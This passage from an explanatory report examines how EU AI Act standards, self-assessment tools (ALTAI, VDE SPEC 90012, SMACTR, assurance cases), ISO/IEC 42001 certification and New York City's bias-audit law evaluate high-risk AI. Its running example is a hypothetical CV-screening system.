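The wording of the quality standard makes this gap more important. In the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, reproduced in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), "quality" can be understood as compliance with all the requirements that the Act places on providers. A manufacturer of brakes might use the word for how well the brakes stop a car. Here it means that the company meets its legal duties, so it can't tell an employer much about whether the system finds good applicants, beyond what those duties require. The same draft puts its procedures for consulting affected people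 about their fundamental rights in an annex that gives information and sets no requirements. (The Commission asked for a new standard partly because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, did not match the Act.)

The three parts of prEN 18229, on logging, transparency and human oversight, are the drafts closest to the original principles. The logging draft has a planned publication date of 30 May 2027. DIN, Germany's standards body, lists its September 2026 edition of the human oversight draft in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The transparency draft was still in development in July. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives that draft's scope as terms, requirements and guidance for organisations that place AI systems on the market. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development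 of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November the Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration, asked the Commission to make the drafting process more open.

The committee also plans a checklist, which appears on the Luxembourg list as a future technical report called "AI Risks - Check List for AI Risks Management". Technical reports provide information rather than set requirements, so completing the checklist would not give a company the presumption of conformity. It could still become influential, because a busy provider may find it easier to follow than the full risk management standard.

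Neither document is likely to settle the hardest question about risk, which is how much of it is acceptable. CEN's *AI Risk Management* explains that the draft standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify any acceptable levels. The provider of the CV screener might decide that the software may misread 2% of CVs, or 10%. An inspector could check that the provider wrote down a limit and stayed below it, but this would not show whether the limit was fair to the applicants. Some legal scholars also object that the Act equates acceptable risk with trustworthiness.

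EU legislators responded to the delays by postponing the high-risk rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those rules were due to apply. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If CEN and CENELEC keep to their schedule, the logging standard will be published about six months before providers need it. In that time, the Commission also has to review and cite the standard, a step that took about three months for EN 18286.

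### Are the duties too burdensome?

Many companies say that the Act requires too much, and their best argument is about small providers. If eight people made the CV screener, they would need a risk management process, an examination of their data, technical documentation, logs, instructions, a quality management system and a plan for monitoring the product after sale. A large competitor already employs compliance lawyers and can spread the cost over hundreds of customers. If the small firm gives up, applicants may end up with a worse system from a bigger company, and the paperwork will not have helped them.

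Missing standards make the problem worse, because every firm has to guess what "appropriate" logging means and may have to rebuild its software when the standard appears. The legislators acknowledged in the 2026 regulation that delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost a provider roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. It made these estimates before anyone had drafted the standards.

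Defenders of the Act can reply that a careful provider would do much of this work anyway, because a company that doesn't know which version of its model scored an applicant will struggle to fix its own bugs. They can add that the provider pays for compliance, but when it doesn't comply, the harm falls on people who have no say in the matter, such as Applicant 212, who loses a job.

The evidence supports the complaint about timing better than the complaint about the duties. Providers can't comply efficiently with a requirement whose details haven't been written. That is a reason to finish the standards, and perhaps to wait for them, but it does not show that providers should be free to sell hiring software that keeps no logs.

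The legislators also extended a simplified form of quality management from the very smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones, and relaxed a duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must "take measures to support" its development, but need not guarantee any particular level. The new duty is easier to prove, since an employer can show an attendance list from a training session, but unlike the old one, it doesn't depend on whether the recruiter understands what a score of 41 means.

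The grace period is hard to reconcile with the regulation's claim to keep the same level of protection. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the new date, it may keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A job applicant in 2029 could therefore be assessed by a CV screener that was never required to keep proper logs. The rule also gives the provider a reason not to change an old design, even when a redesign would make it read CVs better.

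### Is the thing measured the thing meant?

All these texts replace an idea with something easier to observe. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach argued that computer scientists should treat such replacements as social scientists treat measurements. For instance, researchers can't observe a family's socioeconomic status directly, so they often use income instead. Income misses inherited wealth and education, and researchers who use it have to defend the choice. Jacobs and Wallach call what people want to measure a construct, and the step from the construct to something observable its operationalisation.

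They then ask whether the measurement is reliable and whether it is valid. A reliable measurement gives similar results when someone repeats it. Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures the concept it is meant to measure. If two inspectors agree that the CV screener's log has all its fields, their inspection is reliable. But it is not a valid measure of traceability if nobody can use the log to work out what happened to an applicant.

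Jacobs and Wallach describe several ways to examine a measurement's validity. An evaluator can ask whether the measurement covers every important part of the construct, agrees with other accepted measurements of the same thing, and predicts what it should. The evaluator can also ask what happens to people when an organisation starts using it. None of these checks proves validity conclusively, but a measurement that fails one needs a good defence.

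Traceability is fairly easy to check. An auditor could pick twenty rejected applicants at random and ask somebody who had no part in the hiring to reconstruct each case from the records. That person would identify the model version, run the CV through it again and compare the score with the one in the log. If eighteen of the twenty cases match, the auditor has evidence about traceability that does not depend on the company's own account. People who disagree about what makes hiring fair could still accept the result.

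The test works for the draft standard's narrow meaning of traceability, but less well for Joshua Kroll's wider one, which includes why people built the system as they did. An auditor can check that a document explaining the choice of training data exists, but it may have been written afterwards to justify the choice.

### Why fairness is harder

Fairness is hard to treat the same way because people disagree about what it is. Jacobs and Wallach call it an essentially contested construct, meaning the disagreement is part of the concept and more data will not end it. A small calculation shows why this disagreement matters for a standard.

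Suppose that 200 men and 200 women apply, and that 40 of the men and 20 of the women would do the job well. The difference might come from past discrimination in training. The recruiter reads thirty CVs, and the system can fill those places in different ways:

| Measure | 20 men and 10 women | 15 men and 15 women |
|---|---|---|
| Good applicants on the shortlist | 16 men, 8 women | 12 men, 12 women |
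| Share of all applicants shortlisted | Men 10%, women 5% | Men 7.5%, women 7.5% |
| Share of good applicants shortlisted | Men 40%, women 40% | Men 30%, women 60% |
| Share of shortlisted people who are good | Men 80%, women 80% | Men 80%, women 80% |

Each shortlist is fair by one measure and unfair by another. The shortlist of 20 men and 10 women gives good men and good women the same chance of being selected. But it selects women at half the rate of men, well below the four-fifths that American regulators use as a rule of thumb for spotting discrimination. The even shortlist makes the selection rates equal, but a good woman is now twice as likely as a good man to have her CV read.

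Better software would not remove the conflict unless it stopped making mistakes. For each group, let *p* be the share of applicants who are good, *t* the share of good applicants whom the system shortlists, and *v* the share of shortlisted people who are good. The share of unsuitable applicants who get onto the shortlist, *f*, is then:

*f* = *t* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*

If *t* and *v* are the same for men and women but *p* differs, *f* must differ too, unless the system shortlists no unsuitable people. In the shortlist of 20 men and 10 women, *f* is 2.5% for men and 1.1% for women. Alexandra Chouldechova drew attention to this relationship in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), a study of the dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica complained about false alarms among people who did not reoffend, the equivalent of *f*. The company replied that a high-risk label was about equally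 accurate for Black and white defendants, the equivalent of comparing *v*. Both could be right about the numbers, because reoffending rates in the data differed between the groups.

If a standards committee chose one of these measures, inspectors could check fairness as easily as they check a log. But the choice would be a political decision about who should bear the harm from mistakes, and engineers have no special authority to make it. The Act requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm fundamental rights, without choosing a measure. This covers only part of what the 2019 guidelines meant by fairness, which also included accessibility and involving affected people in the system's development.

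Even the narrower duty is hard to carry out, because a provider can't compare rankings across ethnic groups unless it knows applicants' ethnicity, which European law treats as especially sensitive. The 2026 regulation lets more organisations, including employers that use high-risk systems, process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The permission does not oblige these additional organisations to look for bias.

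The calculation also depended on knowing which applicants are good. In practice, an employer sees only how the people it hired performed, and usually only through a manager's ratings. If managers underrate women, a system that accurately predicts the ratings will repeat the error, and an audit based on the same ratings will miss it. Logs don't have a comparable problem, because whether the system produced a score of 41 doesn't depend on a manager's judgment.

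### Accountability on an organisation chart

Accountability is hard to turn into a checkable requirement for another reason. It is a relation between two parties, and a product standard can be used to check only one of them. Article 17 requires the provider's quality management system to include an "accountability framework" setting out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. The draft of EN 18286 has a matching clause on roles, responsibilities and authorities.

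An inspector can quickly confirm that such a framework exists, and it is useful because a regulator who finds a fault needs to know whom to call. But it covers only the provider's half of the relation. A company could assign every task to a named manager and never have to explain anything to anyone outside. Other parts of the Act provide the other half, the authorities and fines, whose strength depends on each country's budgets, staff and political will.

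One could try to measure the relation by its results, for example by counting the complaints an employer receives and the rejections it reverses. These numbers are easy to collect but very hard to interpret. An employer that reversed no rejections last year may have made no serious mistakes, or its applicants may not have known they could complain.

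## How do organisations assess their own systems?

The provider of a CV-screening system can assess its own product without waiting for the missing European standards. It can answer a list of questions, score the system on a scale, put it through a staged internal review, or write an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. These methods differ most in what happens after a poor result.

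### Question lists

*The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, from Europe's High-Level Expert Group on AI, has a set of main questions and follow-ups for each of the seven requirements in the group's 2019 guidelines. The organisation should first assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, for example by asking whether it could discriminate by sex, race or age. A team then works through the list. The group suggests including developers, data scientists, procurement officers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will use the system. The provider of a CV screener could usefully add a recent job applicant.

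The traceability questions cover the quality of incoming data as well as the tracing of decisions. A footnote recommends an automatic check for missing values, gaps and wrongly formatted data. Such a check could have caught the gap in Applicant 212's work history.

The accountability questions cover auditability, including whether independent outsiders can audit the system and whether the organisation has made auditing easier, for example by recording the system's development, the sources of its training data and its good and bad effects. Related questions cover whether suppliers, users and workers can report risks, and whether people harmed by the system can obtain redress.

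A "yes" to any of these questions is worth little without the result of a test, such as trying to reconstruct a sample of rejections from the records, and a note of who will fix any gaps and by when.

Organisations using ALTAI may choose the questions that suit their system and add their own. There is no pass mark, and the expert group does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements. The wording also makes some questions very easy to answer. The only question on stakeholder participation is whether the organisation considered a mechanism for it, so a company that briefly considered one and rejected it can truthfully answer "yes".

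The group's stated aim was to encourage "thoughtful reflection", and the lack of a score may help with that. A team that isn't being graded has less reason to hide a bad answer, though it also has no obligation to act on one.

Before finalising the list, the group interviewed fifty companies in depth and collected responses to two public questionnaires. It called the feedback valuable but did not report in the list what the companies had found difficult. A more informative trial came later, when Markus Borg and colleagues applied ALTAI to a driver-assistance system still in development (*Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI in the Context of Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, 2021). Most of the list fitted, though they could disregard some questions on human agency and transparency. They also found that a supplier alone could not deal with the larger questions about society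 and the environment. They recommended separate versions for different stages of development and different industries, and fewer repeated questions.

This was a single project, but the provider of the CV screener would probably have the same difficulty. For example, ALTAI includes a question on whether the system could cause workers to lose skills, and the answer depends on how each employer's recruiters use the ranking.

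### Scores

An employer choosing between two CV screeners would struggle to compare their providers' written answers. *From Principles to Practice* (2020), a report by the AI Ethics Impact Group, sets out a scoring method called VCIO, for values, criteria, indicators and observables. The group was led by the German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation. A value is a general concern, such as accountability. Criteria define what would fulfil or violate it, indicators are signs that help an assessor judge each criterion, and observables are what the assessor finds.

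*VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) turns the model into a specification, VDE SPEC 90012, developed with a group that included staff from Bosch, Siemens, SAP and BASF. It covers transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. One indicator under accountability is whether people have a defined channel for giving feedback and getting information. The best observable is a body that can give individual answers and force a review of the system, and the worst is no channel at all. Another indicator is who may use the channel, and a system scores lower if only its users can. This is right in the hiring case, because the users are recruiters and the applicants have the most to complain about.

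An assessor can't derive the indicators for a value by logic alone. The AI Ethics Impact Group illustrates this with a lake. People who drink from it want little phosphate, while people who fish in it would accept more, because the fish do better. Both want good water quality but mean different things by it, so someone has to decide whose definition to use when judging the phosphate reading. The group acknowledges that such value judgments enter at every level of the model.

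To grade a system under VDE SPEC 90012, an assessor takes these steps:

1. For each indicator, pick the observable that fits, from A (fully met) to G (not met at all). Skip indicators that don't apply. If the system has several parts, such as two datasets, use the worst result.
2. Convert the letters to scores, from 0 for A to 6 for G, and average the indicators under each criterion. Round to the nearest whole number. An A and a B average 0.5, which rounds to 1, or B.
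3. Check for "anchor" indicators, which override the average. A G on a negative anchor makes the whole criterion a G, and otherwise an A on a positive anchor makes it an A.
4. Average the criteria under each value in the same way, this time without anchors.

The result is five letters, one for each value, with no overall grade. A busy employer may want one anyway. Suppose it averages the letters for two invented CV screeners, X and Y, and will not buy anything below a C:

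| Value | Screener X | Screener Y |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | C (2) | B (1) |
| Accountability | C (2) | B (1) |
| Privacy | C (2) | B (1) |
| Fairness | C (2) | G (6) |
| Reliability | C (2) | B (1) |
| Grade by average | 10 ÷ 5 = 2, or C | 10 ÷ 5 = 2, or C |
| Grade by worst value | C | G |

By the average, both systems pass. If the worst value decides, the employer rejects Y. Nothing about the software has changed, only the arithmetic.

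The AI Ethics Impact Group recommended setting minimum requirements, rather than averaging, when combining results within a single ethical value. The group thought that ethical indicators were more like tests of water quality, where a low salt level does not make up for a bad phosphate level, than school marks, where a good mathematics test can make up for a bad one. For example, a company that tests for bias and ignores the results might as well not have tested.

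Using the lowest grade as the overall grade has drawbacks too. Screener Y gets the same G as a system that fails on everything, and its provider gets no credit for improving privacy from B to A. The group suggested adding a plus sign to reward results above the minimum. For hiring, the lowest-grade rule still seems better, because excellent encryption doesn't help an applicant whom the system rejects for her sex.

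Since VDE SPEC 90012 gives no overall grade, a careful buyer would see Y's G for fairness. But the specification averages the criteria within each value, which the 2020 report had advised against, and this can hide a failure on a single criterion. Accountability has three criteria: records kept over the system's life, arrangements for answering people afterwards, and human oversight. Suppose a provider earns an A for records and an A for oversight but gives people no way to ask questions. Each A counts as 0 and the missing arrangements count as 6, so the average is 2 and the system gets a C for accountability, even though no applicant can get an explanation of anything. Anchors would not help, because they work only within a criterion.

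An employer can protect itself by asking for the grades on each criterion and setting its own minimums, which the specification leaves to buyers and governments. The 2020 report proposed basing these minimums on the risk of the use, judged by how much harm the system could do and how dependent people are on its decision. Dependence is greater when no person checks the output, when people can't switch to another system, and when they can't challenge the result. All three conditions apply to applicants ranked below thirtieth, unless the employer offers a way to complain.

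The report divides uses into five classes, from class 0, which needs no rating, to class 4, where nobody should use AI. As an example, it suggests that a class 2 system might need at least a B for every value. Screener X also fails on that threshold.

### Staged internal reviews

A provider can also have its own employees examine a system before launch. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues set out a procedure for this in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), drawing on practices in aerospace, medical devices and finance. They called it SMACTR, after its stages of scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. The auditors do not belong to the team that built the system.

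| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents | What they might find in the CV screener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish the system's purpose and whom it could harm | Ethical review of the use, social impact assessment | Applicants could lose jobs through errors they never see |
| Mapping | Identify the people involved and interview them | Stakeholder map, interview records, first failure analysis | The file converter came from another company |
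| Artifact collection | Gather the records that development should have produced | Audit checklist, datasheets, model cards | Nobody recorded any tests of CV layouts |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail | Results of adversarial tests, chart of ethical risks | Two-column CVs lose text |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the company's principles and propose remedies | Updated failure analysis, plan for reducing risks, design history file, summary report | The company should replace the converter before launch |

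SMACTR contains a checklist, but only of the documents that ought to exist. Auditors record a missing document as a finding and use it to decide where to test. The design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, collects the documents so that a later reader can reconstruct how the company made its decisions. Managers then decide whether to launch the system, change it or abandon it.

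The failure analysis helps the auditors decide what to fix first. Engineers list the ways a product could fail, often score each one from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to get a priority number. Losing text from a two-column CV might score 7 for severity, 4 for likelihood and 9 for difficulty of detection, giving a priority number of 252. A crash might score 4, 5 and 1, giving 20, because everyone notices it and can restart the software.

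Multiplication can hide a serious problem just as averaging can. A fault that published every applicant's health records might score 10, 1 and 2, which also multiply to 20. The AI Ethics Impact Group warns against judging harm by multiplying damage by probability, since this could rate leaving home without an umbrella before a storm the same as a nuclear accident. Auditors can avoid the problem by investigating every failure above a certain severity, whatever its priority number.

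Internal auditors can examine code and data that the company would never show an outsider, and can do so before anyone gets hurt. But their jobs depend on the company whose product they may want to stop, and the company can keep their report secret. Independent audit is meant to address this weakness. Raji and colleagues illustrated SMACTR, their internal audit framework, with an imaginary company, so their paper shows how a review could work but not how often one would lead a real company to cancel a launch.

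Luciano Floridi and colleagues designed *capAI* (2022) for the AI Act. It takes an organisation through five stages of a system's life: design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. The organisation produces an internal review protocol that it can keep confidential, a summary datasheet for the EU's public database of high-risk systems, and a scorecard that it can show to customers. The later stages are useful in the hiring case because the system may get worse as jobs and CVs change, and somebody has to decide what happens to the applicants' data when the provider withdraws the product. But capAI follows the Commission's original proposal for the Act, so a provider using it now has to check each step against the final law and the 2026 amendments.

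### Assurance cases

Assurance cases come from industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil, where companies use them to argue that a plant is safe. A simple case has a claim, evidence for it, an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim, and rebuttals, which are reasons why the claim might still be false. For the CV screener, with invented figures, one might begin like this:

- Claim: when this employer recruits office staff, version 4.3 of the software omits a job from fewer than 1% of the CVs it reads.
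- Evidence: two people compared the extracted text with the original for 1,000 CVs and found a missing job in four of them.
- Argument: the 1,000 CVs were a random sample of the employer's recent applications, so they should resemble the next ones. Four errors in 1,000 is a rate of 0.4%, and with a sample of this size the provider can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.9%.
- Rebuttal: only 40 of the 1,000 CVs had two columns, but three of the four errors were among them. The error rate for two-column CVs is 7.5%.

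The original claim still holds, because it was about all CVs together. But the provider can no longer use it to argue that the system treats applicants properly whatever layout they choose. The provider has to fix the fault or narrow its claims about the system.

Suppose the provider changes the software to send every two-column CV to a recruiter instead of ranking it. It then tests the change on 300 new two-column CVs, and the software catches them all. If the software missed 1% of such CVs, it would still catch 300 in a row about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The provider can therefore be about 95% confident that the miss rate is below 1%, but can't conclude that the rate is zero.

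The provider cannot answer the rebuttal that the recruiter may not have time to read the extra CVs. If 4% of applicants submit two-column CVs, a vacancy with 400 applicants will add about sixteen CVs to the thirty the recruiter now reads. Only the employer can show that the recruiter has time for them, so its staffing plan has to become part of the evidence.

A provider could have ticked "accuracy tested" on a checklist both before and after it discovered the problem with two-column CVs. In an assurance case, it has to explain why its evidence supports its conclusion, and a critic can attack that explanation. Writing one takes time and expertise that a firm of eight people may not have. A provider can also choose flattering claims and leave out awkward ones, whereas a fixed checklist at least covers the same topics for every provider. The two methods work well together if the checklist determines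 which claims a provider must argue for.

Assurance cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board. Its safety case had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. Many people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. A provider whose screener has sold well for years could easily make the same mistake. The rebuttals should therefore come from somebody who gains by finding them, such as a rival team or a representative of applicants.

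### Requirements without accepted measures

All these methods need evidence, which is much easier to get for some requirements than for others. McCormack and Bendechache (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 63 publications for ways of evaluating the seven European requirements:

| Requirement | Measures in the survey | What remains hard to measure |
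|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Many, comparing results between groups or individuals | Accessibility and the participation of affected people |
| Robustness and safety | Several, such as performance on unfamiliar data and resistance to attacks | Attacks by people with legitimate access |
| Privacy and data governance | Some, such as how much a model reveals about its training data | Whether existing rules for handling data suit AI |
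| Transparency | A few, mostly scores for what a developer discloses | Whether people can understand and challenge a result |
| Human agency and oversight | No established metrics | Whether people can really control the system |
| Accountability | No established metrics | Auditability and the quality of risk management |
| Societal and environmental well-being | No established metrics, though computing power can stand in for energy use | Effects on jobs, culture and democracy |

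*Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) reviews 183 publications and finds a similar divide. Assessors can use established metrics and tests for technical qualities such as accuracy, while human-centred requirements take more ethical, legal and cultural judgment.

Even where metrics exist, researchers often don't explain why they chose one over another, according to McCormack and Bendechache. The AI Act, by contrast, requires providers to document why their performance metrics suit the system. Some popular measures are also doubtful. Researchers frequently test an explanation of a model's output by asking people whether it makes them trust the system more, but a persuasive explanation of a bad ranking would score very well on that test.

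For auditability, the survey found little beyond proposals to check that certain things exist, such as a way to trace decisions, a record of each step, or regulators' access to the training data. It calls for standard metrics that assessors can calculate by interacting with an AI system, and describes manual assessment as inadequate for such complex technology. These metrics are a reasonable goal for robustness but make less sense for accountability, which depends on the organisation. Accountability may lack a metric less because the research is immature than because researchers have looked for one in the system instead of the organisation.

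Assessors could instead test how the organisation handles complaints. With the employer's agreement, they could submit twenty complaints about rankings they know to be wrong, mixed with some about rankings that are right, and count how many errors the employer corrects. With real complaints, they would not know how many deserved to succeed. The test would cover only the employer's own handling of complaints, not whether a court or regulator could make it do better.

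### What practitioners find hard

For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen professionals in Ireland and the UK about assessing AI systems. They recruited the participants from their networks. The participants worked in fields such as data analytics, cybersecurity, marketing and customer support, and none was a machine-learning engineer. The sample is too small and selective to show how common any problem is, but the interviews give a good idea of what goes wrong inside companies.

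Ten of the fifteen wanted clearer lines of responsibility. Departments tended to think another department should handle compliance, particularly the documentation. Eleven had trouble keeping documents up to date. Staff saw documentation as administrative work that distracted them from their real jobs, and the documents fell behind as products changed. People then had to email colleagues, or find whoever had collected the data, to learn what a field meant. Some companies had hurriedly built models that did not work because the builders had misunderstood the data. An assessor who relied on those companies' documents could have made the same mistake.

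Ten participants also said that they had to trust that other companies complied. Some worried about data vendors who falsely claimed that people had consented to the use of their data. An employer answering ALTAI's questions about the CV screener would be in a similar position, since it knows only what the provider tells it about the training data.

Eight participants complained of a lack of assessment tools, but one described a simple technique that worked. A lead data scientist set quality thresholds for incoming data, so the system flagged faults at the source, sooner than the usual measures of model performance revealed them. This technique is close to the check ALTAI recommends in its footnote.

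Better tools would not solve the problem of incentives. Participants described pressure to assess systems so that the systems would pass, and bonuses that depended on compliance certificates. Bias testing was usually informal and depended on an individual taking an interest. A senior data analyst said that in sectors such as finance and insurance, analysts sometimes identified bias and gave senior leaders a choice of models, but the leaders chose mainly by their financial targets.

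## What do outside audits and certificates add?

An outside auditor is freer than a company's own staff to report problems, and customers have more reason to believe a favorable report from an outsider. Verma and colleagues write that the public does not see internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely publish the results.

An audit compares evidence with a standard that somebody set beforehand. To audit the CV-screening system, an outsider needs:

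- Independence: the auditor should not own part of the provider, have helped to build the system or need the provider's next contract to stay in business.
- Access: an auditor with a list of scores can compare men with women. To discover that the software drops text from two-column CVs, the auditor also needs the CVs, the extracted text and permission to run tests.
- A standard to judge by: somebody has to decide in advance how many misread CVs are too many.
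- Competence: the auditor has to understand both the statistics and how recruiters use the ranking.
- A consequence: a bad result should cost the provider something, such as a sale, a fine or the right to sell the system at all.

Many audits have only some of these. The ProPublica journalists who studied COMPAS were independent and competent, but they could not see its formula and had no power over the courts that used it. Verma and colleagues also point out that an audit of a system already in use may find a harm only after it has spread.

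### Certifying the organisation instead of the system

An auditor can examine a particular AI system, for example by running version 4.3 of the CV screener on a thousand CVs. Certification bodies more often examine a management system, meaning the organisation's policies and procedures. The main international standard for managing AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. An organisation that follows it decides which of its activities the management system covers, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, and chooses controls from a reference list or justifies leaving them out. It must also audit itself regularly and correct the problems it finds.

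To get a certificate, a company hires a certification body. The auditors first read the company's documents, then interview staff and inspect a sample of records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between. ISO writes standards but does not certify anyone, and national accreditation bodies check the certifiers. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets the requirements they use to check bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, including what auditors must know about AI. By then, certification bodies had been selling these certificates for more than a year under the general rules for certifying management systems.

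The certificate means that, as far as the auditors could tell from their sample, the company had a management system that met the standard within a stated scope. It does not show that any of the company's products is accurate or fair. The general rules for certifiers forbid companies to put the certification mark on a product in a way that suggests the product itself has passed.

The provider in the hiring example could therefore hold a genuine certificate. Its auditors would look for a procedure for testing new versions and evidence that staff follow it. They would not have to test the software on a two-column CV, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on how many CVs it may misread. A careful employer would also ask to see the certificate's scope, because it might cover the provider's chatbot but not its hiring software.

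Certifying the organisation has an advantage over testing the product. A test of version 4.3 may be out of date when the provider releases version 4.4, but a provider with good procedures will test the new version too. An outsider who returns every year can also notice if the provider isn't following its procedures. An employer still needs the test results, though, because a provider can follow its testing procedure and test the wrong things.

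### New York City's hiring law

The best evidence on compulsory audits comes from hiring. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* took effect in July 2023. Under the law, an employer in the city may use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes the law as the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

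The law covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law would seem to cover an employer whose recruiter never opens a CV ranked below thirtieth. But the employer could argue that the interview counts for more than the score. The law leaves that judgement largely to the employer, so two employers could use identical software and have different duties.

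The audit consists mainly of a calculation called the impact ratio. For each group of applicants, the auditor works out a rate and divides it by the rate of the most successful group:

*impact ratio* = *rate for the group* ÷ *rate for the most successful group*

If the software selects people, the rate is the share of each group that it selects. If it only gives scores, the rate is the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor calculates these rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined.

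Suppose that the 400 applicants in the hiring example consist of 100 white men, 100 white women, 100 Black men and 100 Black women. By definition, about half of them score above the median:

| Group | Applicants | Above the median | Rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 110 | 55% | 1.00 |
| Women | 200 | 90 | 45% | 0.82 |
| White applicants | 200 | 110 | 55% | 1.00 |
| Black applicants | 200 | 90 | 45% | 0.82 |
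| White men | 100 | 60 | 60% | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.83 |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 0.83 |
| Black women | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.67 |

The software's impact ratios for sex alone and race alone stay above 0.8, the threshold in the American four-fifths rule of thumb, but its ratio for Black women is well below that. The city was right to require figures for sex and race combined, because the separate figures don't show this gap.

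However, Local Law 144 does not adopt the four-fifths rule or any other threshold for passing. The employer can publish the 0.67, send out its notices and keep using the software. Other discrimination laws still apply, and the published figure might help somebody sue under them.

The choice of rate can also make the software look less biased. On a shortlist of twenty men and ten women, the software selects women at half the rate of men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.5. But if the auditor treats the software as a scoring tool, the minimum calculation uses the median score as the cut-off, and the employer has to publish a ratio of 0.82 for women. Both figures are correct, but the employer doesn't use the median as its cut-off when it selects candidates.

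The ratio also doesn't measure how well the software finds suitable people. Given enough applicants, a program that ranked CVs at random would score close to 1.00 for every group. Because nobody compares CV layouts, the audit would not find the fault that left out ten years of Applicant 212's work experience.

Small samples also make the ratios uncertain. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval around the ratio of 0.67 runs from about 0.50 to 0.89, so data from this one vacancy can't show whether the software's long-run ratio would be below 0.8. Employers can reduce this uncertainty by pooling data with others that use the same tool, although the pooled result may not describe any one employer well. Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted 20% of the impact ratios for this reason,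 mostly for indigenous groups.

This uncertainty is one argument against a pass mark. A fixed threshold would fail some employers through bad luck and tempt others to adjust the measurement until they passed. The law instead depends on publicity. Job seekers are supposed to avoid employers with bad results, and employers are supposed to choose fairer software to avoid losing applicants or being sued. This can work only if job seekers can find the audits.

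### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested this a few months after the law took effect. They trained 155 Cornell University students for an hour, then had them search for audits and notices as a job seeker might. The students spent up to half an hour searching each employer's website and its pages on two job sites. Most of the employers in the sample had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to employers such as restaurants or warehouses.

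Among 391 employers, the team found eighteen with a published audit and thirteen with a notice. Only eleven had both. Among the 267 employers with vacancies in the city at the time, the team found only fourteen audits and twelve notices.

The study can't show whether the roughly 95% of employers with no published audit broke the law. An employer might not use such software, might not know about the law, might have decided that its software is outside the law's scope, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have an audit that it keeps private. It might email notices after people apply, which the students could not see because they did not submit applications. Or it might have posted everything where people are unlikely to look. Some of these are legal and others are not. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public can't tell whether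 an employer without an audit is breaking the law because it can't tell whether the law applies.

Their team emailed the employers and got 26 replies. Twenty-three said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York because of the law.

Of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. Wright and colleagues doubt that the software was really that fair. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8 for some group. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. One employer in New York posted an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, took it down before the study began, and did not answer when the researchers asked why.

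An employer could have a sound financial reason not to publish an audit. The fine for a violation is between $500 and $1,500 a day, so one violation lasting a year would cost at most $547,500. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published audit would give the plaintiffs their evidence. The threat of federal enforcement has since weakened, because in April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcement based on unequal outcomes, but applicants can still sue.

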